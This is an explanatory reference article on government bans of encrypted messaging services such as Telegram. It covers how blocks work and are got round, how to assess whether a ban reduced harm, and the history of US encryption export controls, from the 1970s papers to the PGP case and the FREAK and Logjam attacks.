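# Banning an encrypted messaging service: whether it stops the harms, and whether published encryption can be taken back

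## What a ban on a messaging service does, and how to tell whether it worked

A ban on a messaging service is a legal order that makes the service unavailable in a country. Governments have issued such orders against Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal, citing fraud, terrorism, exam cheating and unrest. Network operators and app stores carry out the order through technical measures, together called the block. Authorities in 16 countries had restricted access to Telegram by July 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Iraq and Jordan both announced blocks on Telegram on 16 November 2026. Jordan's Public Security Directorate cited extremism, blackmail, threats and illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Jordan blocks access to Telegram nationwide citing security risks*.

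Opponents usually answer that the harm will move to another channel and that published encryption cannot be withdrawn. The first claim is about behaviour, and may be true of some crimes but not others. The second depends on what the government is trying to withdraw, and on whether the banned service used the published encryption at all.

### What end-to-end encryption protects

Most online services encrypt data on its way from a phone to the company's servers. The company holds the keys, so it can read what arrives. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys only on the sender's and the recipient's devices. The sender's app scrambles the message before it leaves the phone, the server stores and forwards the scrambled version, and the recipient's app unscrambles it. An operator that receives a subpoena then has only "useless encrypted junk" to look at, as the cryptographer Matthew Green put it in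 *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024).

Encryption hides what people write, but not the metadata, meaning who wrote to whom and when. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can still read the chat, and a cloud backup may contain a readable copy.

Meta's WhatsApp, which has about three billion users, completed its move to end-to-end encryption in 2016 and applies it by default to personal messages, group chats and calls. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* lists exceptions, chiefly chats with businesses that use Meta to store or answer their messages. Two lawsuits allege that Meta can read users' messages: a class action, and a suit by the Texas attorney general that Ars Technica reported in *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). In *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (2026), Green found no solid evidence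 in the class action's complaint and argued that copying messages on such a scale would almost certainly leave traces in the app's code. Signal, run by a nonprofit, encrypts every message and call end to end and offers no other mode.

Telegram is different, despite its reputation. It encrypts ordinary chats, which it calls cloud chats, only between the user's device and its own servers. Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, a manual for its support staff, says this data is "theoretically accessible"; to protect it, the company splits the keys and keeps the parts in different jurisdictions. Only "Secret Chats" are end-to-end encrypted. They are limited to two people, and users have to switch them on for each conversation. Green needed at least four taps to do so on an iPhone, and the other person had to be online at the time.

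Few people seem to choose Telegram for that feature. The service is more popular for its unencrypted group chats and broadcast channels, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation noted in *Telegram misrepresented amid founder's arrest*. One person can use a channel to post to millions of readers, and a public group can hold thousands of members.

So a ban that politicians and reporters describe as a blow against encryption often targets material that anyone can read. India blocked Telegram in June 2026 over channels that sold supposedly leaked questions from a medical entrance exam, according to The Straits Times' *Why is Telegram getting into trouble around the world?* (2026). The questions were fake. End-to-end encryption did not make these channels hard to stop, because sellers have to let in strangers to find customers, and police can join the same way.

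### Knowledge, software and service

A government that wants encrypted messaging gone might be after any of three things, and they differ greatly in how removable they are.

The knowledge is the mathematics and the published designs that explain how to build such a system. Signal publishes its technology so that other companies will adopt it, and WhatsApp built its encryption on the Signal protocol. WhatsApp's encryption would keep working even if every Signal server shut down.

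The software is that knowledge written as programs. Signal's complete code, for both the app and the server, is on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. A competent engineer can download it and compile a working copy. WhatsApp keeps its source code private, but people can download old compiled versions of the app. A state can make software harder to get, but it can't easily remove the copies people already have.

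A messaging service consists of servers, accounts, a company that pays the bills, and, most importantly, the people who can be reached on it. Someone who compiles Signal's code and starts a private server has an excellent encrypted messenger but nobody else to message. A ban acts on the service. The knowledge of how to build one plainly survives, but that doesn't determine whether a hundred million people keep using the app.

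### How a block works, and how people get round it

When someone opens a messaging app, the phone finds the numeric address of the company's server, sends data to that address through a network operator, and waits for an answer. A government can interfere at any of these points. It can also interfere when people install the app, or punish them for using it. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest guide to the network methods. Most governments with long experience of censorship combine several of them.

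**DNS tampering** interferes with the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name into a numeric IP address. An operator under orders can make its directory return a false address, an error or nothing. Users can get around this by changing their settings to use a DNS server abroad, or by using a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere that hides from the local network which service they are using. An app that has its servers' addresses in its own code can skip the lookup. Turkey tried DNS tampering on Twitter and YouTube in March 2014, and Twitter became more popular. Turkish operators then blocked IP addresses too, and finally hijacked requests to the foreign DNS servers that people had switched to. Errors can cause widespread outages. In January 2014, a misconfigured Chinese filter sent all requests that passed through the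 national firewall to a single domain, causing what Hall and colleagues describe as probably the largest internet outage in history.

With **IP address blocking**, the operator's routers discard all traffic to the listed addresses. Changing a DNS setting doesn't get around this, so users need a VPN or a proxy (a relay whose own address isn't on the list). The service may also evade the block by repeatedly moving to new addresses. The method is effective, but it can also block unrelated sites, which often share an address with the target. China once blocked all of GitHub for three days because of one collection of files.

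How much else a block disrupts depends on whose addresses are blocked. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) measures this for Snowflake, a tool that relays blocked users' traffic through volunteers' connections. By blocking 5% of the networks in the data, a censor could cut off more than half of the volunteers' relays. This would make none of the 100 most popular websites unreachable, and only about 3.5% of the top million. The damage rises sharply once the censor also blocks large cloud companies such as Amazon. A service on rented cloud servers is therefore hard to block by address without disrupting many other sites. Blocking relays on home connections disrupts fewer websites, though it may also break services that link users' computers directly.

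**Deep packet inspection and throttling.** Deep packet inspection equipment examines the traffic itself, not just its address, for patterns that identify a service. It cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, but it can identify the service without reading them, because most encrypted web connections begin by naming the server in unencrypted text. The size and timing of the data give further clues. The equipment is costly, can slow the whole network, and sometimes catches unrelated traffic that looks similar.

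Messaging services and VPNs get round a block by disguising their traffic. Some messaging services used to put the name of a large, harmless website in the visible part of a connection and their own name in the hidden part, until the companies that owned those websites' names stopped the practice. VPN developers make their traffic resemble ordinary browsing, and censors learn to recognise it. China's system also contacts suspect machines using a circumvention tool's own protocol, and if a machine answers correctly, the system identifies it as running that tool.

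The same equipment can slow a service down instead of cutting it off, as Russia did to Twitter in 2021. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes work by Xue and colleagues, who found the throttling at seven of their eight test points in Russia. It limited speeds to about 130–150 kilobits per second, too slow for video. A VPN defeats throttling unless the censor slows the VPN too. Cruder throttling affects everyone. Iran slowed connections before its June 2013 presidential election, at times for all traffic, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025).

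Russia has since gone further and, during local shutdowns, allows access only to sites on an approved list. Domańska and Chawryło (2025), in *The Great Russian Firewall*, count at least 30 regions where the authorities have introduced such whitelists since September 2025. A VPN does not get around these whitelists, and they cut off the rest of the internet.

**App store removal.** Apple and Google can withdraw an app from their stores in one country. This stops most new installations but doesn't affect existing ones, so India did not rely on it. In June 2026 the two companies delisted Telegram there, and the app then stopped working for existing users too, although it still worked over a VPN (Deccan Chronicle, *Telegram Stops Working for Existing Users in India but Operational on VPN*, 2026). People get around a delisting by using a store account registered abroad or, on Android, by installing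 the app from a file. Those who keep an old copy may miss security updates. Governments can also press the stores to remove VPN apps, which people use to get around bans. Apple removed more than 100 of them for Russian users, while Google, under similar pressure, removed six.

**Penalties for users.** Technical workarounds don't protect users from fines unless they conceal what the users did. Since September 2025 Russia has fined people for advertising circumvention tools and has treated VPN use as an aggravating circumstance when someone commits an offence. Using a VPN for lawful purposes remains legal. Such penalties affect much more than the conduct they target, because people who are unsure what the law forbids also avoid lawful material. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of what people didn't write or read.

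### Did use fall, did the harm fall, and what did it cost?

These three questions apply to every ban, and an answer to one is often passed off as an answer to another.

Working out whether use fell starts with checking whether the block took effect. The best public evidence comes from OONI Probe, free software that volunteers run on their own connections to test whether services are reachable. *OONI measurements of the Telegram blocks in Iraq and Jordan* (2026) reports that before the November block, volunteers in Iraq ran 67 to 80 Telegram tests a day and almost all came back normal. On 16 November, 33 of 72 tests showed anomalies, and from the next day all of them did. WhatsApp and Signal tests in Iraq stayed at their usual level, which rules out a general network failure. Jordan had only one to eight Telegram tests a day before its block, so the start of that block is harder to date. In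 mainland China, about 96% of Telegram tests were already anomalous, so a new block would barely show in the data.

Counts of blocked connections can overstate a ban's effect, because users may still get through with a VPN. Counts of users can understate it. Monthly audience, the number of people who open a service at least once in a month, may hold steady while daily use collapses. Russia's throttling of YouTube looks like a success if judged by traffic but a failure if judged by monthly audience. Domańska and Chawryło put the fall in traffic at 80% by February 2025, yet the monthly audience had slipped only from 96 million in March 2024 to somewhat under 90 million.

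Checking whether the harm fell requires counting outcomes such as money lost to fraud, attacks carried out and exam papers leaked, whichever channel was used. A drop in police reports that mention Telegram is very weak evidence, because a fraudster who switches to phone calls no longer appears in those reports but is still stealing.

The harms of a ban include collateral blocking, in which people lose unrelated services and lawful uses of the banned one. Telegram had more than 150 million users in India when the government blocked it over the exam channels. People in Ukraine have used it during the war for warnings of Russian attacks, and the government there barred it only from the work phones of officials, soldiers and critical infrastructure staff. Other harms come later, when people move to channels that are easier to monitor.

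Whether a ban reduces harm depends heavily on the kind of harm. Fraud, recruitment and mass broadcasting require reaching strangers, so both sides have to get past the block. A swindler with a VPN cannot use the banned service to reach a pensioner without one. A ban can greatly reduce these harms, unless the public moves together to another app and the offenders follow. A small closed group, such as five people who know one another and are planning an attack, needs no audience. Its members can quickly agree on a new app and have a strong reason to do so. End-to-end encryption also matters most to such groups, so banning a single service tends to achieve least in the cases where encryption does obstruct the police.

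### A rough accounting

The following formula is this reference's own bookkeeping device and not an established model:

share of harm removed = s × (1 − e) × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of the harm that runs through the service, e is the share of that harm that gets past the block, and d is the share of the remainder that moves elsewhere. Suppose that 15% of a country's fraud runs through the banned app, close to the 16% that Russia's central bank attributes to messaging apps in general. If 40% of that fraud gets past the block and half of the rest moves to other channels, the ban removes 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%, of the country's fraud. The values of e and d are invented for illustration.

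A ban can reduce the harm by at most s, so with no circumvention or displacement, this one would remove 15% of the fraud. Displacement matters as much as circumvention. If d rises to 0.9, the ban removes only 0.9% of the fraud. Both e and d are shares of the harm, not of the users, and determined offenders probably circumvent a ban more than ordinary people do. If the new channel suits offenders better than the old one did, d can exceed 1, and the ban then increases the harm.

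Nobody observes e and d directly, so officials tend to compare the harm before and after a ban, but a fall does not show that the ban caused it. Governments usually act when a problem is at its worst, and a milder month tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever anyone does. The occasion for the harm may pass. India's ban was to run until 22 June 2026 and the exam took place on the 21st, after which nobody had a reason to buy the questions. Banks may tighten their checks and police may make arrests in the same weeks. Recorded harm may also fall because victims stop reporting it or investigators lose sight of channels they used to read.

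Sometimes restrictions start before the ban itself, which leaves no clean baseline for comparison. *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes six months of mounting pressure, including an end to voice calls, ahead of a full block reportedly planned for 1 April.

A persuasive estimate of a ban's effect needs a comparison to approximate what would have happened without the ban. This can be a region or group of users that the order did not reach, or a similar harm that never depended on the app. The data need to go back far enough before the ban to show that the comparison and the harm being studied followed similar trends.

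## United States, 1976–2000: trying to contain published encryption

For more than twenty years the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption. Widely used encrypted messaging services did not yet exist, so officials tried to restrict research papers and later software. They failed to stop either from leaving the country. But for much of the 1990s they kept strong encryption out of many products that ordinary people used, and the weak encryption used instead was still causing security failures in 2015.

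### A method that fits on a page

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key, the number that scrambles and unscrambles the text. Governments sent keys by courier, but this was impractical for strangers doing business over a computer network. A million users make about 500 billion possible pairs, and each pair would need its own key. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a secret key even if others could read everything they sent each other.

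Their method uses remainders. The expression "25 mod 23" means the remainder when 25 is divided by 23, which is 2. With very small numbers, the exchange goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, p = 23, and a base, g = 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 and sends Bob the 8.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He works out 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 and sends Alice the 19.
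4. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
5. Bob raises Alice's number to his: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Each has worked out 5 to the power 6 × 15 in a different way, so both now have the number 2, which neither sent over the line. They can use it as the key to an ordinary cipher.

An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. To find the shared number, she needs to know which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. She can try all 22 possibilities in a few minutes. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a prime 200 binary digits long, Alice would need at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations by the best method then known. They had no proof that a faster method didn't exist. Mathematicians have since found some, so modern systems use much longer primes or, like the Signal protocol, a variant based on elliptic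 curves.

In 1977 three researchers at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, devised a second method, RSA. Each user multiplies two large prime numbers together, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the published number, but only someone who knows the primes can unscramble it. Martin Gardner explained RSA to Scientific American readers that August in *A new kind of cipher*, and told them Rivest would send the full technical memo to anyone who mailed him an envelope with 35 cents in stamps. About 7,000 people asked for it, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), so a government trying to withdraw the idea would have had to collect those memos as well as every copy of the magazine.

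Gardner's column also carried a $100 challenge to decrypt a message locked with a 129-digit number. Rivest had estimated that factoring a slightly smaller number would take 40 quadrillion years of computing. In 1994, 17 years after the column appeared, a team using about 1,600 computers factored the challenge number into primes, according to the mathematics worksheet *RSA 129*. RSA remained usable because users could choose longer numbers.

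### The first attempts to stop publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, to warn that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, but he gave only his home address (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

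Hellman and two students were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium in October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal but, as Hellman recalls, warned that the university couldn't pay the fine or go to jail for them if a court convicted them. Hellman, who had tenure and was easier for Stanford to defend, gave the students' talks while they stood on stage, and nobody prosecuted him.

The NSA's new director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a law restricting such research. An internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade and the Carter administration was wary of curbing academic freedom. Inman then persuaded researchers to send the agency their papers voluntarily before publication, an arrangement that lasted about a decade. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application,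 according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

The NSA had more success influencing technical standards. IBM had designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses used widely. The NSA asked for a 48-bit key instead of IBM's 64-bit key, and they settled on 56 bits. Researchers could freely publish work on better ciphers, but most companies bought products that followed the standard.

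### Encryption as a munition

Meyer had cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which covered everything on the US Munitions List. The list was mostly weapons but included encryption software. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which normally consulted the NSA. The maximum criminal penalty was a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, according to Masson's *The Genie Let Loose* (1996).

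Within the United States, people could make, buy and use any encryption they wanted, but exporting it was restricted. Under the rules in force from the end of 1996, "export" included putting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the person who posted it took steps to keep them out. One protester sold a T-shirt printed with a machine-readable encryption algorithm. Wearing it in front of a foreigner might have been a crime, as Route Fifty's *The latest weapon in encryption war* pointed out.

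Software companies got a partial exemption in 1992, when the government agreed with their trade association to quickly approve mass-market products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits (ones and zeros). Applications to export anything stronger for general use usually failed. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) describes how many firms stopped applying and built what they knew they could export.

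The government had serious reasons for these controls. Reading foreign communications was one of its main sources of intelligence, and a State Department official told a court that encryption could hide the plans of terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armed forces. Officials also worried about losing a way to pick out suspicious messages. While few people used encryption, an encrypted message was a clue that the sender might have something to hide. If every fax machine and email program encrypted by default, the NSA would lose that clue even where it could break the cipher. According to a report by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, cited by Masson, the controls were meant partly to preserve this way of picking out messages and to keep track of commercial ciphers the NSA might one day have to break.

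Congress asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to examine the policy. Its 1996 report treated the controls as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, which nobody could prevent for good, so a leak did not make them pointless. Each year of delay gave the agencies another year of readable foreign traffic and more time to adapt. The committee took the loss to intelligence and police work seriously, but it also counted the crimes and foreign spying that encryption would prevent. It concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and recommended relaxing the export controls progressively without abolishing them.

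The administration's own compromise was the Clipper chip, a device for secure telephones, which the public rejected. Its 80-bit key was much stronger than anything exportable, but two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key so that investigators with a wiretap order could listen in.

### PGP and the book that scanners could read

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to put public-key encryption on home computers. He hurried to finish it because a 1991 Senate bill included a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government access to the plain text of messages. He gave the program away free so that it would be in wide use before any such law could pass.

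Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled sending his encryption program, PGP, to two friends in June 1991. One posted it to a network for peace activists. The other uploaded it to local bulletin boards and to an internet newsgroup, marked "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label was only advisory and did not limit where the newsgroup system sent the posting, although Zimmermann had thought it would. Volunteers abroad soon began improving the program, and the second version, in September 1992, came out in about ten languages.

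The US Customs Service investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years. In the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, which he wrote for a later court case, he said that agents detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and refused his requests for a lawyer. The government closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. By his own account, the investigation had made PGP more popular. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) reported that Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, told him the agency had feared that PGP's published source code would teach many other people to write strong encryption software.

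While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann and MIT Press printed the source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explained that they did this because readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and the government would find it politically hard to ban the export of a book on sale in any bookshop. MIT Press asked the State Department in January 1995 to confirm that the book was exempt, got no answer, and published it in March at $55. By September, a mathematician in Bremen had described in *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995) how to rebuild the program from a shop-bought copy.

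In 1997, the company Zimmermann founded did this again on a much larger scale, printing PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages, in a typeface designed for scanners. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020) described handing a packed courier box at a meeting of privacy activists to an acquaintance, who sent it abroad. Ståle Schumacher and other volunteers scanned the pages in Norway. About 80 people corrected the errors, according to a mailing-list post (Antonomasia, 1997, *Text Formatting in Literary Works*). The finished code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August. US export officials looked into the shipment but dropped the matter after about two weeks because they concluded that selling a book was legal.

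The volunteers did all this work to produce a legal copy. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that an unauthorised copy of the new version was already on a Dutch server while they were scanning. Anyone abroad who didn't care about American law could download it. The book mattered more to companies and careful users, who wanted a legally exported copy.

### Whether source code is speech

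The distinction between code printed in a book and code on a disk soon reached the courts. Phil Karn, an engineer at the telecommunications company Qualcomm, asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The State Department allowed the book but then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing essentially the same code, calling the disk a defence article. In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose new rules kept the distinction. Karn (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, told Congress that his disks were no longer munitions, "merely 'encryption items'", but that he could still go to jail for exporting one.

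Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed without deciding that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the code. But he found that the controls were aimed at what the disk could do, not at any ideas on it, and he would not second-guess the president on national security. The appeals court sent the case back after the move to Commerce and never ruled on the speech question.

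Daniel Bernstein got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence for the program, for English instructions explaining it, and for his academic paper, though it dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program has translated it. She concluded that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a government veto over speech before it happens, which American courts almost never allow. This veto was especially broad because officials could refuse a licence whenever they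 thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision.

The victory was considerable but narrow, because Fletcher confined it to source code as cryptographers use it and left open whether the compiled programs people run are speech. In September 1999 the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then rewrote the rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the trial judge dismissed the case after the government promised not to enforce several of them against researchers.

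The ruling that still stands came in a case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. He lost in the trial court, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed* includes Junger's description of the ruling as the leading case on the subject. However, it binds federal courts in only four states, and it did not strike down the export rules. The judges accepted that because code also makes computers do things, the government may regulate it if the danger is real and the restriction goes no further than necessary. None of the three cases concerned the right to run a messaging service.

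### Foreign competition and the rules of 2000

By then the controls had an economic problem that no court could solve, because other countries had their own cryptographers and most did not restrict exports as tightly. Masson reports that an early count by the American software industry found 215 encryption products from 20 foreign countries. Of these, 84 used DES, an American design subject to American export controls. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish programmer, released Secure Shell, a program for logging in to remote computers safely. Karn estimated in evidence to Congress that within about two years it had hundreds of thousands of users, and perhaps as many as a million.

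In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University published a fuller survey. They found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, so foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere when American companies had to turn them away. The researchers did not count users, however, and many of the products may have sold very little.

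The government lifted most of the export controls on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to a handful of embargoed countries remained illegal and some of the notification rules survived, so Zimmermann's statement that the restrictions "finally collapsed" that year is a little too strong.

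### What people actually used

The controls failed completely to stop foreigners from learning how to encrypt, but they did much better at holding back the encryption built into ordinary products. Froomkin observed in 1996 that the United States still had no mass-market product for strong encryption, although it had the mathematicians and programmers to make one. Windows 95 came with no encryption. American companies dominated the world market for such software and did not want to maintain two versions of each product, so Americans often got the weak version that the law allowed for export.

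Netscape, which made the leading web browser, did maintain two. The domestic version used 128-bit keys for secure connections, and the export version used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.
- 2¹²⁸ is about 340 trillion trillion trillion, or 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

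In the summer of 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP, published a recording of a connection secured with Netscape's 40-bit encryption and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key in eight days using the idle time of about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Volunteers broke a second challenge later that summer in about 32 hours. An intelligence agency with purpose-built machines could presumably have done it far faster. Wells Fargo required customers to have Netscape's domestic version before they could write cheques online to anyone they chose.

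It is harder to say how much of the weakness to blame on the controls. Inman later recalled that encryption spread abroad much more slowly than the NSA had feared because hardly anyone outside governments wanted it: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Karn blamed the controls for the poor cipher in new American digital mobile phones, which the industry had designed in private, partly for fear that publishing it would be illegal. Three researchers showed that an attacker could break it on an ordinary computer in minutes or hours. But Karn was suing the government at the time, and even he assigned some of the fault to industry politics and public apathy. Netscape's browser is better evidence. The company sold both versions at the same time, and they differed because of export law, so in that case the controls plainly made people less safe. Other companies chose how to respond to the rules.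 Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes the founder of C2Net, who hired programmers abroad to avoid them and recalled that most of his competitors had sold their foreign customers "broken products".

### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, they first negotiate which encryption to use. In the 1990s, servers had to deal with both domestic browsers and export browsers, which the law limited to weak encryption, so engineers built export options into the negotiation. These options used 40-bit keys for the data and limited the RSA and Diffie–Hellman numbers that protect the key exchange to 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. After 2000 the law no longer made these options necessary, but many server operators never switched them off.

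In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which they demonstrated on the NSA's public website. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wifi, intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it into a request for export-grade RSA. A server that still supports the old option replies with a 512-bit key. Browsers should reject this key because they didn't request it, but a bug in software from Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made many accept it. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its two primes and can then read and alter the traffic. By 2015 this calculation took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept using the same export key until someone restarted them, so one calculation could expose many visitors.

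Logjam, which another team disclosed two months later, did the same to Diffie–Hellman. This time the flaw was in the design of the negotiation, so even a browser without bugs could be tricked into accepting a 512-bit prime. The prime is public, like the 23 in the worked example above, and thousands of people can use the same one. Most of the computation needed to break an exchange depends only on the prime. After a week of calculations for a 512-bit prime used by about 82% of the vulnerable servers, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites still accepted the export option when the team tested them, and browser makers responded by refusing to connect with such short primes.

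## The argument that encryption cannot be taken back, and where it stops

Many people drew a general lesson from the failure of the American export controls: once strong encryption is public, no government can get rid of it. The usual phrase is that the genie is out of the bottle. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The methods of strong encryption are public.
2. People all over the world have copies of free, working code that uses them.
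3. No single country controls that code or the people who write it.
4. People set on doing harm will switch to it if a government takes away the product they use now.
5. A ban therefore disarms only the law-abiding.

Tim May made an early version of this argument. He helped found the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who wanted to protect privacy by writing encryption software. In *Cyphernomicon*, May (1994) listed several "It's Too Late" arguments. He wrote that personal computers were already everywhere, many of them ran encryption programs, and nobody monitoring a line could tell an encrypted message from software. He thought these facts would defeat any effort to take encryption back "short of police state intervention", which he thought might still happen. Later versions of the argument tend to leave out that exception.

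The argument came back after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, when politicians in several countries talked of restricting encryption. Fish (2016) wrote in *The genie is out of the bottle* that encryption was so widespread and so easy to build into new software that banning it was practically impossible. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, has said much the same for years. Zimmermann (2023) told a conference, "There's no way to roll the clock back here," and pointed to PGP, the Signal protocol and WhatsApp's two billion users.

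The debates after 2014 were usually about laws that would force companies to build a backdoor, a way in for the police, into their products. Banning a service is a different measure, and the difference matters for the last two steps.

### Public methods and free code

Nobody seriously disputes the first two steps. Carl Ellison, a cryptographer whom May cites, went further and argued that encryption had never been contained in peacetime America.

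The free material is also very good. Signal publishes the full specification of its protocol, including how it solves a problem left open by the 1976 exchange between Alice and Bob, that Bob's phone may be off when Alice wants to write. Bob's app prepares a batch of public numbers in advance and leaves them on the server. Alice's app fetches a set, combines it with her own secret numbers in several Diffie–Hellman calculations, and computes a shared key without waiting for Bob. When his phone comes back on, it does the matching calculations and gets the same key.

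After that, the two apps derive a new key for every message, using a function that nobody knows how to reverse. They also carry out a new Diffie–Hellman exchange each time the conversation switches from one sender to the other. Someone who steals today's key can't use it to decrypt yesterday's messages, and a new exchange soon stops the thief from reading later ones too.

Large groups need a more efficient method. In July 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published Messaging Layer Security (MLS) as RFC 9420. The simple way for a member of a 1,000-person group to replace a key is to encrypt the new secret 999 times, once for each other member. MLS arranges the members in a tree, like the bracket of a knockout tournament, and everyone below a junction shares the key at that junction. In a well-filled tree the member encrypts only about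 ten times, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Anyone may build on the standard without asking permission.

Programmers don't have to work from the specifications, because free libraries already implement the difficult parts. In *Encryption*, a blog post arguing that encryption cannot be taken back, a programmer expected to be able to build a secure messaging scheme on a desert island with only the software already on a laptop.

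A law can treat encrypted messaging and online banking differently according to who holds the keys, even though the mathematics is the same. This makes the argument weaker in its popular extended form, which holds that a state can't forbid encrypted messaging without breaking online banking. Fish quotes a remark by Zimmermann that suggests this, that strong encryption between a browser and a bank leaves no room for a government wiretap. But the bank holds a key to that connection, and Zimmermann himself drew the distinction in his 2023 talk, saying that police don't mind this kind of encryption because they can go to the bank and demand its records.

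### 865 products in 55 countries

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) provides the best evidence that no country controls encryption. The researchers asked readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog and newsletter to suggest products, received about 600, and found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores, GitHub and general searches. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Germany was well ahead of the other foreign countries, with 112. About 44% of the foreign products were free, and a third were open source, meaning that anyone could read and copy the code.

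Some makers could also move to another country. Silent Circle, a company selling secure calls and messages, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. That same year, the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a file encryption program, abandoned it. By the time of the survey, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania were continuing it in separate versions.

This strongly supports the claim about control, but it is limited evidence about messaging. Schneier and colleagues counted products, not users. Only 104 of the 546 foreign products encrypted messages, and the full list includes password managers, VPNs and toolkits for programmers. TrueCrypt is a particularly easy case, because someone who encrypts a disk doesn't need anyone else to have the same program. The survey's statement that foreign products were as good as American ones rests largely on the makers' marketing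 material.

Another of the survey's findings is a problem for the argument that encryption cannot be taken back. The survey was modelled on George Washington University's 1999 count, but very few of the products in that count reappeared in 2016. Schneier and colleagues attribute this to how quickly everything on the internet changes, which is probably right. The knowledge survived those 17 years, but most of the products built on it disappeared or changed beyond recognition, even though no government was trying to suppress them.

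### Whether people set on harm will switch

Schneier and colleagues inferred from the number of alternatives that "switching is easy" and that smart criminals and terrorists would do it, but they did not study anyone switching. They conceded that a backdoor would catch criminals too lazy or too stupid to change products, and argued that the police would catch such people anyway because they make other mistakes. That may be true, but it is a guess about how policing works. If it is wrong and most offenders are lazy, a measure that catches only those offenders could still be worth having.

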